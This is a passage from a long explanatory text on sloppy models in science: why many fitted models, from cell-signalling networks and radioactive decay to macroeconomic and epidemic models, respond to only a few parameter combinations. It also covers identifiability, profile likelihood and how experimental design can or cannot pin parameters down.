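The output can also be very sensitive to a parameter that the data leave uncertain. With k fixed, changing c by 7% raises the cost by half a unit. If k can adjust to compensate, c can change by 35% for the same increase. Brown and colleagues found an extreme case in the PC12 model. Changing any one of 37 parameters by a factor of two, with the rest fixed, made the fit significantly worse, but when the others could adjust, each was uncertain by far more than a factor of two. When they scored the model only on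 ERK instead of all the proteins with data, the number of sensitive parameters fell from 37 to nine.

About 80% of the eigenvector directions in the PC12 model were sloppy enough to vary more than tenfold across the ensemble. The stiffest direction was roughly the balance between the reactions that switch off the neighbouring proteins Ras and Raf and those that switch them on. It controlled how the network responded in the first few minutes. Mutations in Ras and Raf can cause disease, and Brown and colleagues suggested that stiff directions could reveal the control points of less familiar networks.

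### Seventeen published models

Gutenkunst and colleagues then tested whether the PC12 model was unusual. They collected 17 models, including that one, mostly from BioModels, an online database of published models. The models covered cell division, daily rhythms, metabolism, signalling and the development of fly embryos. All were systems of differential equations, with from about ten to more than 200 parameters.

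Most of the original papers had not fitted or measured their parameters systematically, so there was often no data set to calculate a cost from. Gutenkunst and colleagues used each model's output at its published parameter values, θ*, as the reference. Their cost is an average squared change in that output:

χ²(θ) = 1/(2 N_c N_s) · Σ (1/T_c) ∫ [(y(θ,t) − y(θ*,t)) / σ_s]² dt

Here y is the amount of one chemical species over time, and σ_s is its largest value. The sum covers all N_s species in the model and N_c experimental conditions, each lasting a time T_c. The conditions were those in the original paper, except where including them all was infeasible. The test is a demanding one for sloppiness because it assumes complete data on every chemical in the model, which no real experiment supplies.

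In all but one of the models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the sloppiest direction was more than 1,000 times as wide as the stiffest. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so any cutoff between stiff and sloppy combinations would be arbitrary. For example, if 48 eigenvalues covered a factor of a million evenly, each would be about three quarters of the one before it.

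Most of the directions mixed many parameters, so modellers could not simply pick out and delete the unimportant ones. This also makes the search for control points look less promising. Brown and colleagues could give their stiffest direction a biological meaning, but across the 17 models the directions looked fairly random, and Gutenkunst and colleagues doubted that these directions would help much in simplifying a model.

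Sloppiness also occurs outside biology and in simple models. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, found it when fitting a sum of 48 decaying exponentials, a model that can be written in one line. Fitting a flat plane to data, a standard form of linear regression, was not sloppy, because the eigenvalues were roughly equal in size. They argue elsewhere that sloppiness arises because different parameters have redundant effects.

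Sloppiness may also explain why random parameter sets work surprisingly often in some models. One of the 17 models describes the genes that lay out the segments of a fruit fly embryo. About one in 200 random choices of its 48 parameters gave the right pattern. If all 48 mattered equally and independently, each random value would need about a 90% chance of being acceptable. *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology* (Daniels, Chen and colleagues, 2008) points out that if only five combinations of parameters matter, each needs only about a 35% chance. On this view, the gene network may tolerate changes to most of its reaction rates without evolution having selected for that tolerance.

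The survey examined models rather than cells, and each set of eigenvalues describes the misfit only near one parameter set. For the PC12 model, Monte Carlo runs covering a much wider region showed the same sloppiness. But error bars calculated from the Hessian can still be badly wrong. The companion paper used both methods to calculate a range for the activity of Mek, the protein that activates ERK, after NGF treatment. The Hessian gave a far wider range than Monte Carlo sampling, so wide that a result contradicting the model could have gone unnoticed. In other cases the Hessian can make the range too narrow, which could lead a modeller to reject a model that is consistent with the data.

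### Why more of the same data helps so little

The PC12 model had only 68 readings for its 48 parameters. To see whether more data would help, Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated what would happen if each of the 17 models had 100 times as many readings as parameters, which would be 4,800 for the PC12 model. They assumed that each reading had an error of 10% and that each model was exactly right.

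In most of the models, many parameters still had a 95% interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end. The width of the acceptable region shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so taking a hundred times as many readings makes the region only ten times narrower in every direction. If the region is 1,000 times as wide in one direction as in the stiffest, a modeller would need a million times as many readings of the same kind to reduce that width to the stiffest direction's current width. Different kinds of experiment may do much better, and Hagen, White and Tidor (2013) explore that possibility for this same network in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*.

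### Measuring the parameters instead

The other obvious remedy is to measure the reaction rates one at a time. Gutenkunst and colleagues tested this on the PC12 model's prediction of ERK activity after EGF stimulation with PI3K blocked. Two branches of the network don't affect this prediction, which leaves 24 parameters. They imagined that someone had measured these directly, drew 1,000 parameter sets at random from within the measurement errors, and ran the model with each set.

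The researchers had to assume that all 24 parameters were measured to within 25% to get a prediction nearly as precise as the one from the original fit. They considered even one such measurement in a living cell a challenging experiment. They then supposed that 23 parameters were known this well, but that the rate at which Raf activates Mek was known only to within a 1,000-fold range. The predicted range became so wide that it would probably be useless, even though every parameter was still better known than after the original fit, which had given a narrow range. Leaving out any one of about 18 of the 24 measurements had a similar effect.

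The storm example shows why. If someone measures c and k separately, each to within 25%, the flow on day 1 could be anywhere from 5.6 to 15.6 millimetres, because both errors could push the product the same way. Fitting ruled out the combinations that gave the wrong product, so the flow was between 9.6 and 10.0 millimetres in all three surviving GLUE runs. Separate measurements can't rule out those combinations unless they are precise enough to constrain the stiffest direction.

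This comparison is especially favourable to collective fitting because the prediction closely resembled the data. The original fit included ERK's response to EGF without the drug, so the data already constrained most of what the prediction depended on. The day 10 flow in the storm example is less favourable because the fit left it uncertain by a factor of nearly four.

The hypothetical measurements were also conveniently centred on the best-fit values. Real ones might not be, because fitted parameters often compensate for things the model leaves out. For instance, one pathway in a model may represent two in the cell, so its fitted rate differs from the true rate of either. Transtrum and colleagues warn that setting parameters to their true microscopic values could prevent such a model from fitting the data at all. Beven's attempt to run a catchment model on soil measurements may have failed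 partly for a similar reason.

### Predicting a cell without understanding it

Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should worry about the quality of their predictions, not their parameter values. That is reasonable advice for forecasting, but many biologists build models to find out how a cell works. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, argue that sloppiness makes this harder for the same reason it helps prediction, which is that the output hardly depends on much of the mechanism.

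Gelens and colleagues illustrate this with two models of the cycle that makes a frog embryo's cells divide about every 40 minutes. The detailed model has 13 parameters. Two are the rates at which the cell makes and destroys a protein called cyclin, and the other 11 describe the switch that cyclin controls. The minimal model replaces the switch with a response curve measured in separate experiments, which leaves three free parameters. They scanned combinations of the two cyclin rates to see which could produce the observed period. About 85% of the combinations could do so in the detailed model, given suitable values for the other 11 parameters, compared with only about 2% in the minimal model.

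Much of the gap between 85% and 2% may come from the extra measurement given to the minimal model, the switch's response curve, and not from the model's simplicity. Gelens and colleagues reply that giving the detailed model the same curve would not determine its 11 internal parameters, because many combinations of them produce the same curve. That seems right, but the scan varied the two cyclin rates. If the switch affects the period mainly through its response curve, fixing the curve should narrow the range of those rates in the detailed model too.

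## Why do so many models respond to only a few parameter combinations?

The survey of 17 cell models showed that sloppiness is common, but not where it comes from. Part of the explanation is already visible in a model with two parameters, which describes the radiation from a mixture of two radioactive substances:

y(t) = e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t)

Each substance decays at its own rate, k₁ or k₂, but the detector records only the total.

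### Two decays

Let the rates be 1 and 1.2, and suppose the detector follows the signal perfectly at all times. The cost of a wrong pair of rates is half the area under the squared difference between the wrong curve and the right one. Working out the integral gives the Hessian in terms of the log rates:

H_ij = 2 k_i k_j / (k_i + k_j)³

| | log k₁ | log k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| log k₁ | 0.250 | 0.225 |
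| log k₂ | 0.225 | 0.208 |

The entries are all similar because a 1% rise in either rate lowers the curve by nearly the same amount at nearly the same times. The eigenvalues are about 0.456 and 0.0028, a ratio of 162. The region of parameters that fit about equally well is therefore about 13 times (the square root of 162) as long in the sloppy direction as in the stiff one.

The curve starts at 2. Raising both rates by 10%, a step in the stiff direction, lowers it by up to 0.07. Raising the slower rate by 10% and dividing the faster one by 1.1, a step in the sloppy direction, changes it by less than 0.003 at every point.

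Adding a third substance with a rate of 1.44 makes the model much sloppier. The eigenvalues become 0.622, 0.0100 and 0.000056, so the region of good fits is now about 105 times as long in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. In the sloppiest direction, the slowest and fastest rates rise while the middle one falls, and their effects almost cancel.

In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, Waterfall, Casey and colleagues did a similar calculation for twelve common radioactive isotopes. Each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the smallest was ten billion times smaller than the largest. They assumed the correct model and a complete record, so a shortage of readings could not have caused this spread.

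### Parameters with overlapping effects

Waterfall and colleagues also worked out why the eigenvalues fall by a roughly constant factor. They assumed that the parameters are interchangeable, as the decay rates are, so that swapping any two leaves the output unchanged, and that all the parameters lie close to their average. Their deviations from that average are d₁, d₂ and so on.

Since the order of the parameters makes no difference, the output can depend on the deviations only through their sum, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes, and so on. When one parameter changes slightly, the sum changes at a rate of 1, the sum of squares at 2d and the sum of cubes at 3d², where d is that parameter's deviation. If no deviation exceeds 0.1, the second rate is at most 0.2 and the third at most 0.03.

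The data therefore respond strongly when all the parameters move together, weakly when their spread changes, and even more weakly when they are rearranged in finer ways. Eigenvalues measure squared sensitivity, so if ε is the typical deviation, they shrink in proportion to 1, ε², ε⁴ and so on, and are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The paper's title names the matrix that holds these powers of the deviations.

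In the two-decay model, moving the second rate from 1.2 to 1.1 roughly halves the gap between the rates. By this argument, the small eigenvalue should shrink to about a quarter of its value, and it falls from 0.0028 to 0.0008.

One step in the argument relied on a claim about matrices that Waterfall and colleagues had checked numerically but could not prove. Quinn, Wilber and colleagues proved it in *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models* (2018).

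The bigger difficulty is that the parameters of real models are not interchangeable. The rate at which a cell makes a protein has a different effect from the rate at which two proteins bind. Waterfall and colleagues conjecture that real models contain groups of parameters that are nearly interchangeable within each group. They illustrate this by also treating the starting amounts of the isotopes as unknown. The rates then compensate for one another, as do the amounts, and each group has its own evenly spaced eigenvalues. This example makes the conjecture plausible, but it doesn't establish that a signalling network contains such groups.

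### Smooth outputs

Another argument assumes only that the output changes smoothly with time, or with whatever else the experimenter varies, and doesn't need the parameters to be interchangeable. Once some points on a smooth curve are fixed, the curve can't vary much between them, however many parameters produced it.

A standard theorem about interpolation makes this exact. It applies to a model's possible curves between times 0 and 1 if the n-th derivative of each curve, divided by n!, never exceeds 1 in size. The average of any number of decays with rates between 0 and 1 meets this condition. Each curve then stays within 2/4ⁿ of the lowest-degree polynomial through n well-placed points on it.

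| Points fixed | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.002 |

A model that averages 20 decays has 20 rates. If two choices of those rates give curves that agree at five such points, the curves stay within 0.004 of each other everywhere between times 0 and 1. Measurements with an error of 0.01 could not distinguish the curves, so they could reveal at most about five combinations of the 20 rates.

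Transtrum and colleagues conclude that a sloppy model in effect interpolates between data points. The guarantee does not hold outside the range of the data. At time 3, the same formula with five points allows a gap of about 93, which does not restrict a curve that lies between 0 and 1.

Quinn, Wilber and colleagues extended the argument to the whole set of outputs a model can produce. They wrote each output curve as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a series of curves in which each wiggles more than the last. When the output is smooth, the largest possible coefficient shrinks by a constant factor from one polynomial to the next. Changing the parameters can therefore alter the curve's broad shape a lot but its finer wiggles very little.

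The result was checked on three models with little in common: a sum of 11 decays, the speed of a reaction controlled by an enzyme, and the number of people infected in an epidemic. In all three, the room for variation shrank at close to the predicted rate, a factor of about 3.8 from each direction to the next. The guarantee is weaker when the experimenter varies two conditions at once, such as time and temperature.

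A mixture of fast and slow processes also produces a wide range of eigenvalues, but Quinn and colleagues say that the pattern appears even without such a mixture. A sloppy signalling network stays sloppy when a modeller sets all its rate constants to 1.

### The model manifold

The set of all outputs a model can produce has a shape that we can measure. Suppose the detector reads the two-decay signal at times 1, 2 and 3. Each pair of rates gives three numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all possible pairs of rates form a curved sheet, called the model manifold. With 68 readings, the manifold lies in 68-dimensional space. Finding the best fit means finding the point on the manifold closest to the data.

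The two-decay sheet fits into a box about 3.5 long, 0.55 wide and 0.1 thick. One end is the point (2, 2, 2), where neither substance decays, and the other is (0, 0, 0), where both vanish instantly. Speeding up or slowing down both decays together moves the output along the length of the sheet, while changing the difference between their rates can move it only a short way across.

Models with more parameters have more thin dimensions. Quinn and colleagues measured the manifolds of several models by starting at one point and travelling in each direction until they reached an edge. The widths fell by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next. They call this shape a hyperribbon, after an ordinary ribbon, which is much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick.

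These widths are better evidence than eigenvalues, which depend on how the modeller writes the parameters. If a modeller fits a quadratic, a + bx + cx², to data spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the largest eigenvalue is over 500 times the smallest because the terms have overlapping shapes. Waterfall and colleagues point out that one can write the same polynomials as a sum of Legendre polynomials, whose shapes do not overlap. All the eigenvalues are then equal, although the model can still produce the same curves.

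Sloppiness in the eigenvalues therefore depends partly on which parameters people choose. But scientists often have good reasons for their choice. A drug or mutation changes a particular reaction rate, so biologists want to know that rate, even if some obscure mixture of 48 rates would be easier to estimate. Unlike the eigenvalues, the widths of the manifold do not change when the modeller rewrites the model in terms of different parameters.

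### Removing parameters that do not matter

The edges of a manifold are simpler models. The two-decay sheet has three edges, where one rate is zero, one rate is infinite, or the two rates are equal. On each edge, only one rate is left to choose. If the manifold is thin, some edge lies close to the best fit, so the simpler model there gives nearly the same output.

The manifold boundary approximation method finds such edges in four steps:

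1. Fit the model, calculate the Fisher information matrix and pick out the sloppiest direction.
2. Follow that direction across the manifold along a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface, until it reaches an edge.
3. Look at what has happened to the parameters. Some will be heading for zero, infinity or equality with each other. Rewrite the equations in that limit, which leaves one parameter fewer.
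4. Adjust the remaining parameters so that the new model matches the output of the old one, then start again from step 1.

The modeller stops when removing another parameter would spoil the fit. In the two-decay model, the slower rate rises and the faster one falls along the path until they are equal. The simpler model is 2e^(−kt), and with k = 1.093 it differs from the original by less than 0.003 at all times.

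The sloppiest direction usually mixes many parameters, but Transtrum and colleagues show that the mixture often becomes simpler on the way to the edge. At the end of the first path in the PC12 model, a reaction's maximum speed and the concentration at which it begins to saturate both grew without limit, while their ratio stayed fixed. In that limit the reaction never saturates, and only the ratio is needed.

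Repeating the procedure reduced the PC12 model from 48 parameters to 12 and from about 30 differential equations to six. The small model fitted the same data, made the same predictions as the original papers, and was no longer sloppy. One of its 12 parameters combined seven of the original ones.

The method depends on the manifold having suitable edges. *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (2016) examined several classes of model and found that most had them, and that many familiar approximations were edges experts had identified by insight. But some useful simplifications are not at an edge. If one particle's influence on another can be positive or negative, the natural simplification is to set it to zero, which is in the middle of its range.

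A removed parameter may also matter a great deal outside the data. In *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, Freeborn (2024) gives the example of two pendulums joined by a string, with only the first set swinging. Over the first few swings, the rate at which energy passes between them hardly affects the motion, so the method removes that parameter. In the reduced model, the first pendulum swings at full strength forever. In the full model, it slows to a standstill as its energy passes to the second pendulum, then starts swinging again.

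*Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (Kumar, Parimi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case from engineering. Earlier researchers had applied the method to an 11-parameter model of an electricity generator, using a record from three to five seconds after a disturbance. The method removed five parameters, including the rotor's inertia and the friction on it. This was surprising because those two parameters govern how the rotor swings, which is the best-known part of a generator's response.

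The swing dies out within about a second, so almost none of it was left to observe when the record began. When Kumar and colleagues used the first two seconds instead, inertia became the best-determined parameter. The reduced model was adequate for records that began late, but an engineer could not use it to predict the first second of the next disturbance.

### Sloppiness in models of the economy

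Researchers continue to find sloppy models in new fields. *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* (2025) reports sloppiness in a standard ecological model of how species affect each other's growth. *When many noisy genes optimize information flow* (2025) found eigenvalues spanning nearly four powers of ten in a model of 25 genes. Economics is a harder test of how general the pattern is, because some economic models are built on quite different principles from biological ones.

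*Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues, 2021) applied the method of the 17-model survey to six dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models and one agent-based model. In DSGE models, the type economists most often use to study monetary policy, random shocks push an economy away from a steady state. Three of the six come from a textbook and have 9, 12 and 13 parameters. The other three, which economists had fitted to data, have 35, 50 and 51. The agent-based model, Mark-0, has 14 parameters and simulates many separate firms, each following rules of thumb about hiring, prices and wages.

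The eigenvalues spanned several powers of ten in every model. In the DSGE models they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in biology, but the stiffest directions often lined up with single parameters. Most of those parameters described the random shocks, such as how long a shock lasts. Once they were fixed, the parameters describing how the economy itself works had comparatively little effect on the output. An economist could therefore use one of these models to match the usual ups and downs of an economy and learn little about the behaviour behind them.

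Mark-0 had a different spectrum, with two large eigenvalues and the rest clustered around 1/100,000 of the largest. The sloppiest direction is therefore about 300 times as long as the stiffest. Small eigenvalues take very long simulations to estimate, so the true values may be more spread out than this cluster suggests.

The two large eigenvalues reflect sudden changes in how the simulated economy behaves. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2024) describes four phases. In the first, nearly everyone has a job, and in the second, nearly everyone is unemployed. In the third, some unemployment persists because firms that cannot borrow keep going bankrupt. In the fourth, employment is usually high, but crises occur from time to time without any outside shock.

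Two parameters largely determine the phase: the ratio of firms' hiring speed to their firing speed, and how much debt a firm can carry before it goes bankrupt. With unlimited credit, the economy settles into full employment if the ratio is above a critical value and collapses into mass unemployment if it is below, with no gradual transition between the two.

Naumann-Woleske and colleagues found that the stiffest direction generally pointed towards the nearest such boundary. One step in that direction took the model from full employment to persistent unemployment. Starting from mass unemployment, a step led to recurring crises, and starting from persistent unemployment, it made unemployment much worse without changing the phase. Steps of the same size in the sloppiest direction changed almost nothing. Each step was large enough to multiply a single parameter by 2.7, so these results show where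 the boundaries lie but not how easily an economy might cross one.

The stiffest directions also pointed to the share of their money that households spend as a cause of phase changes, which an earlier analysis by hand had missed. The researchers then used the stiff directions to search for phases automatically, but the search did not always find them all. When only two parameters varied, it often missed the recurring crises, which occur in a small region. When all 14 could vary, it missed full employment from the starting point that had worked best with two or three. In the two-parameter space, the search needed about 640 simulations, while scattering trial points needed about 580. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues expect the search to do better with more parameters.

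### Models that are not sloppy

Sloppiness disappears when each parameter affects the data in a distinct way, as expected if it comes from overlapping effects. For example, fitting a plane to data avoids sloppiness because each coefficient multiplies a different variable. If those variables are not closely correlated, changing one coefficient cannot make up for a change in another. Waterfall and colleagues found no sloppiness even when fitting a plane with 48 coefficients to 68 data points, the same numbers as in the PC12 model. Sloppiness is also absent when a separate experiment isolates each parameter.

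Sloppiness does not appear in every large matrix. When Waterfall and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of a random 48-by-48 matrix, the values did not spread over many powers of ten.

The same model can be sloppy or not depending on when someone observes it. Transtrum and colleagues describe particles that hop along a line, with parameters for the chance of landing on each nearby site. After one hop, the particles' positions show all of these chances. After many hops, they show little more than the particles' average drift and spread, because very different hopping rules lead to the same bell-shaped distribution.

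A model can be sloppy even when all of its parameters are well known. Quinn and colleagues give the example of the standard model of the universe, which cosmologists fit to the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Its eigenvalues cover a wide range, but the measurements are precise enough to determine even the sloppiest parameter combination well.

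## Can better experiments pin the parameters down?

In the generator model, an earlier record was enough to determine the inertia. Perhaps biologists could likewise learn the PC12 model's 48 reaction rates by choosing better experiments. They have argued about this since 2010, partly because people treat four related ideas as one.

### Four ideas that people confuse

Structural non-identifiability would arise in the storm example if nobody had measured the rain. An unknown R would then replace the 100 millimetres:

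flow = R · c · k · (1 − k)^(t−1)

R and c appear only as a product, so even perfect measurements of the flow could not determine them individually. The Fisher information matrix therefore has an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

Practical non-identifiability can remain even when the rain is known. Two exact readings of the flow would then determine both c and k. But with three readings that each have an error of 1 millimetre, the Fisher matrix at run C gives c a 95% range of about 0.28 to 0.91. Whether that range is too wide depends on the purpose. Evangelou, Stankovic and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* that practical non-identifiability has no agreed definition.

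Sloppiness depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, while practical identifiability depends on their sizes. With a detector error of about 1 unit, the model of three radioactive substances had eigenvalues of 0.622, 0.0100 and 0.000056. If a better detector cuts the error by a factor of 1,000, every eigenvalue grows by a factor of a million. The largest is still about 11,000 times the smallest, so the model is just as sloppy. But the smallest is now 56, so the data determine even the sloppiest combination of parameters to within about 13% (1/√56).

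A sloppy model can therefore be identifiable. *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, a 2014 preprint, found that all the models it examined, of various sizes, were both sloppy and structurally identifiable. A model can also be unidentifiable without being sloppy. If one step of a reaction finishes long before the first reading, the data may determine every other rate well but not determine that step's rate at all. The eigenvalues then fall into two groups with a gap between them, instead of spreading out evenly.

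Equifinality is broader than sloppiness because it covers rival equations as well as rival parameter values. The observed flows in the storm example were 10, 8 and 7 millimetres, and the best fit of the original equation predicts 1.9 millimetres on day 10. In a rival equation, the store releases a smaller share of its water as it empties, and the flow on day t is 10/(1 + 0.22(t − 1)). This equation fits the observations slightly better, giving 10, 8.2 and 6.9 millimetres on the first three days, but it predicts 3.4 millimetres on day 10. A Fisher matrix calculated for either equation contains no information about the other.

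Hydrologists who speak of equifinality accept that every model is somewhat wrong, and they allow for this when they decide how closely a model must fit the data. The usual Fisher matrix accounts only for measurement error, so the range of parameter values it allows keeps shrinking as readings accumulate, even if the equations are wrong and no parameter values are correct.

### Why rescaling changes the eigenvalues

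If an experiment's readings shift by 10 standard errors when a length changes by one metre, the Fisher information about that length is 100 per square metre. The same experiment with the same result gives 10⁻¹⁶ per square nanometre if the length is expressed in nanometres.

Logarithms remove this dependence on units, but the eigenvalues still change if the modeller rewrites the model with other parameters, as with the Legendre polynomials. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones, the new Fisher matrix is JᵀFJ. The eigenvalues in the storm example are 347 and 4.6, but both become 1 if the modeller measures distance in steps of 1/√347 in the stiff direction and 1/√4.6 in the sloppy direction. The model then no longer looks sloppy, but this change of parameters doesn't reduce the uncertainty in c.

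White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) point out in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that a suitable choice of parameters can turn the positive eigenvalues into any other positive numbers. A zero eigenvalue stays zero under any reversible change of parameters, so structural non-identifiability, unlike sloppiness, doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized.

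### Profile likelihood

Rescaling doesn't change which values of c fit the data, so a modeller can test practical identifiability by looking for those values directly. Profile likelihood does this for one parameter at a time. The modeller holds the parameter at some value, refits the others, records the best score, and repeats this for many values. If the errors are normal, the values whose best score is within 3.84 of the minimum form an approximate 95% range.

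The four early readings of logistic growth used earlier lie exactly on a curve with a ceiling of 100 and a rate of 0.5, and each is assigned an error of 10%. This time the rate can vary in the fit.

| Ceiling held at | Best rate | Score above minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| No ceiling | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The range starts just above 9, a little beyond the last reading of 6.9, and has no upper limit. A profile that rises on one side and stays flat on the other is typical of practical non-identifiability. If the parameter were structurally non-identifiable because another could fully compensate for it, the profile would be flat on both sides.

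The Fisher matrix does much worse here because it uses only the curvature at the best fit. Its 95% range for the ceiling is roughly 0.0005 to 20 million. The lower end is impossible because the quantity has already passed 6, and the upper end is misleading because the data do not put an upper limit on the ceiling.

The upper edge of a dotty plot is a rough version of the same curve. Profile likelihood finds that edge by optimisation, so it needs fewer runs and is less likely to miss a narrow peak.

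### An index for growth models

Profiles are awkward to compare when a model has many parameters, and deciding whether one is flat can be a matter of judgement. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, propose a single number for each parameter, the practical identifiability index:

index = log₁₀(upper end of the 95% range / lower end)

An index of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower end. They describe a parameter as tightly constrained if its index is below 0.1, weakly constrained from 0.1 up to 1, and poorly constrained at 1 or above.

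They tested the index on simulated epidemics whose true parameters they had chosen. For each setting, they generated 500 noisy data sets and fitted the model to the first part of each. To get a 95% range, they simulated 300 new data sets from each fitted curve and refitted the model to them, a method called the parametric bootstrap.

A longer record usually helped. For pure exponential growth with the least noise, the median index of the growth rate fell from 0.07 with 20 time units of data to 0.004 with 50. Another test used a logistic curve with an extra parameter that lets early growth be slightly slower than exponential. The curve's true ceiling, the final size of the epidemic, was 20,000 cases.

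| Variance of the noise | Index of ceiling at time 20 | Reported 95% range at time 20 | First window with index below 1 | Ranges containing 20,000 at time 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the mean | 1.89 | 13,000 to 992,000 | 50 | 76% |
| 6 times the mean | 1.11 | 73,000 to 958,000 | 60 | 87% |
| 11 times the mean | 1.11 | 74,000 to 962,000 | 60 | 42% |

The growth rate's index was below 1 by time 20 or 30, but the ceiling's index fell below 1 only with data from around the peak in new cases or later. By time 90, the ceiling's index was practically zero.

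The noisier data give a smaller index at time 20 even though the ranges reported for those data do not contain the true value, so the smaller index does not mean the ceiling is better known. The fitting program could not try ceilings above a million, and that limit probably accounts for much of the narrowing of the range. Karami and colleagues warn that an index can reflect such limits instead of the data.

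Narrow ranges sometimes missed the true value at the end of the epidemic too. Across all the models, 104 of 135 cases were tightly constrained by the longest record, but in 27 of those the 95% range contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The fitted model also had the right structure in every simulation, which forecasters usually can't count on.

Adding a different kind of measurement often narrowed parameter ranges more than collecting the same data for longer. In a model where infected people go through an incubation period, the rate at which they leave it had an index of 0.61, a fourfold range, when estimated from 70 time units of new-case counts. Adding counts of the people currently infectious reduced the index to 0.04, a range of about 11%.

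### Five experiments out of 164,500

The storm example shows why the kind of measurement matters. Fisher matrices from independent readings can be added together. Adding a second reading on day 1 raises the smaller eigenvalue from 4.6 to 5.5, while adding a reading on day 10 instead doubles it to 9.2. The day 10 flow is only 1.3 millimetres, barely more than the measurement error, but it depends on c and k differently from the early flows.

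In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* (2010), Apgar, Witmer and colleagues applied this idea to the PC12 model. They simulated 164,500 possible experiments, each with some dose of EGF, NGF or both, and with the levels of up to three proteins raised or lowered a hundredfold. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%. They then repeatedly added whichever experiment determined the most new directions. Five experiments were enough to determine all 48 parameters to within 10%.

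More complicated experiments determined more parameters.

| Proteins altered per experiment | Experiments needed | Parameters determined to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None, doses only | 2 | 25 |
| Up to one | 17 | 45 |
| Up to two | 8 | 47 |
| Up to three | 5 | 48 |

In the first and third rows, more experiments of the same type brought no improvement. The combination of experiments mattered more than the quality of each one. When Apgar and colleagues picked the experiments that were most informative individually, or picked at random, even 20 experiments did not determine all 48 parameters.

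Part of the reason lies in how the model describes enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions. A common formula for the speed of such a reaction, the Michaelis–Menten equation, is

speed = k_cat · E · S / (K_M + S)

where E is the amount of enzyme and S the amount of the substance it acts on. If S is much smaller than K_M, the speed depends only on the ratio k_cat/K_M. Many reactions in the normal cell are in this state, so an experimenter who leaves the cell alone can learn the ratio but not the two parameters. Raising the level of a protein can push S high enough to saturate the enzyme, and the speed then depends on k_cat alone.

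### How much came from having more data?

Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011), in *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, replied that part of the improvement came from having far more effective data points. Transtrum's lecture slides, *Optimal Experimental Design* (2017), compare the two sets of data. The original fit used 68 readings of a few proteins, with an assumed error of 20%. The five designed experiments assumed about 200 times as many measurements, with readings of every chemical in the model at 100 time points and an error of 10%. Even then, the eigenvalues covered five powers of ten, so the model was still sloppy.

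The objection is correct but does not explain most of the result. Two hundred times as many readings of the same kind would narrow each range by a factor of about 14 on a logarithmic scale, so a millionfold range would still be nearly threefold. Apgar's randomly selected experiments also had plentiful data and did not determine every parameter. Transtrum, who co-wrote the objection, accepts in the slides that the three main conclusions stand: the parameters can be estimated accurately, the chosen experiments make biochemical sense, and no fundamental limit stops further effort from improving the estimates.

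In *Reply to Comment on "Sloppy models"*, Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) restated their finding as the claim that the parameters are "in principle knowable". This claim assumes a correct model and ideal measurements. Nobody had carried out the five experiments, and measuring every chemical in a cell at 100 time points would be very hard.

The design also relied on parameter values that the experimenter does not yet know. Apgar and colleagues noticed that some K_M values in the model were unusually large, and built an alternative with more standard values that fitted the original data equally well. For that version, 15 experiments that each altered one protein were enough, whereas the original had needed combinations of three. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* describes the same weakness in a 12-parameter model of transport inside cells. Designs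 based on the Fisher matrix at an unreliable best fit reduced uncertainty less than designs that used many possible parameter sets.

Other critics have questioned how much sloppiness matters. In 2014, Christian Tönsing, Jens Timmer and Clemens Kreutz accepted the pattern of eigenvalues but argued that sloppiness comes from correlations between the effects of different parameters, and that well-chosen experiments can reduce it. According to Transtrum's summary, they found that taking readings at shorter intervals generally did not help. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* grants that noise and practical constraints may make a model's sloppiness unavoidable, but rejects the inference that its parameters can't be estimated reliably.

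### When the model leaves something out

All of these calculations assume that the model is right. Apgar and colleagues stated this assumption, and White and colleagues tested what happens when it is false.

White and colleagues could not carry out the five experiments on real cells, so they built a more detailed model to stand in for reality. The PC12 model uses the Michaelis–Menten equation, which approximates a process in which an enzyme first binds its target, then either releases it unchanged or converts it. The detailed model includes each of these steps for every enzyme, which raises the number of parameters from 48 to 70. White and colleagues fitted this model to simulated data from the original experiments and got a good fit. They then used it to generate data for the five designed experiments, added noise, and fitted the 48-parameter model to the noisy data.

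With about 7,000 data points, a model without serious errors should score about 7,000. The 48-parameter model typically scored over 100,000 and never less than 96,000. The approximation was not obviously poor, since White and colleagues had chosen parameters for which it should have been accurate to within 10% for each reaction in isolation. The misfit was similar when they repeated the test with many other 70-parameter sets that fitted the original experiments.

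The omitted details had effects too small to notice in the original experiments, but the designed experiments made them detectable. In the 70-parameter model, about 60 combinations of parameters now affected the readings by more than the noise, and no setting of 48 parameters could reproduce all of their effects.

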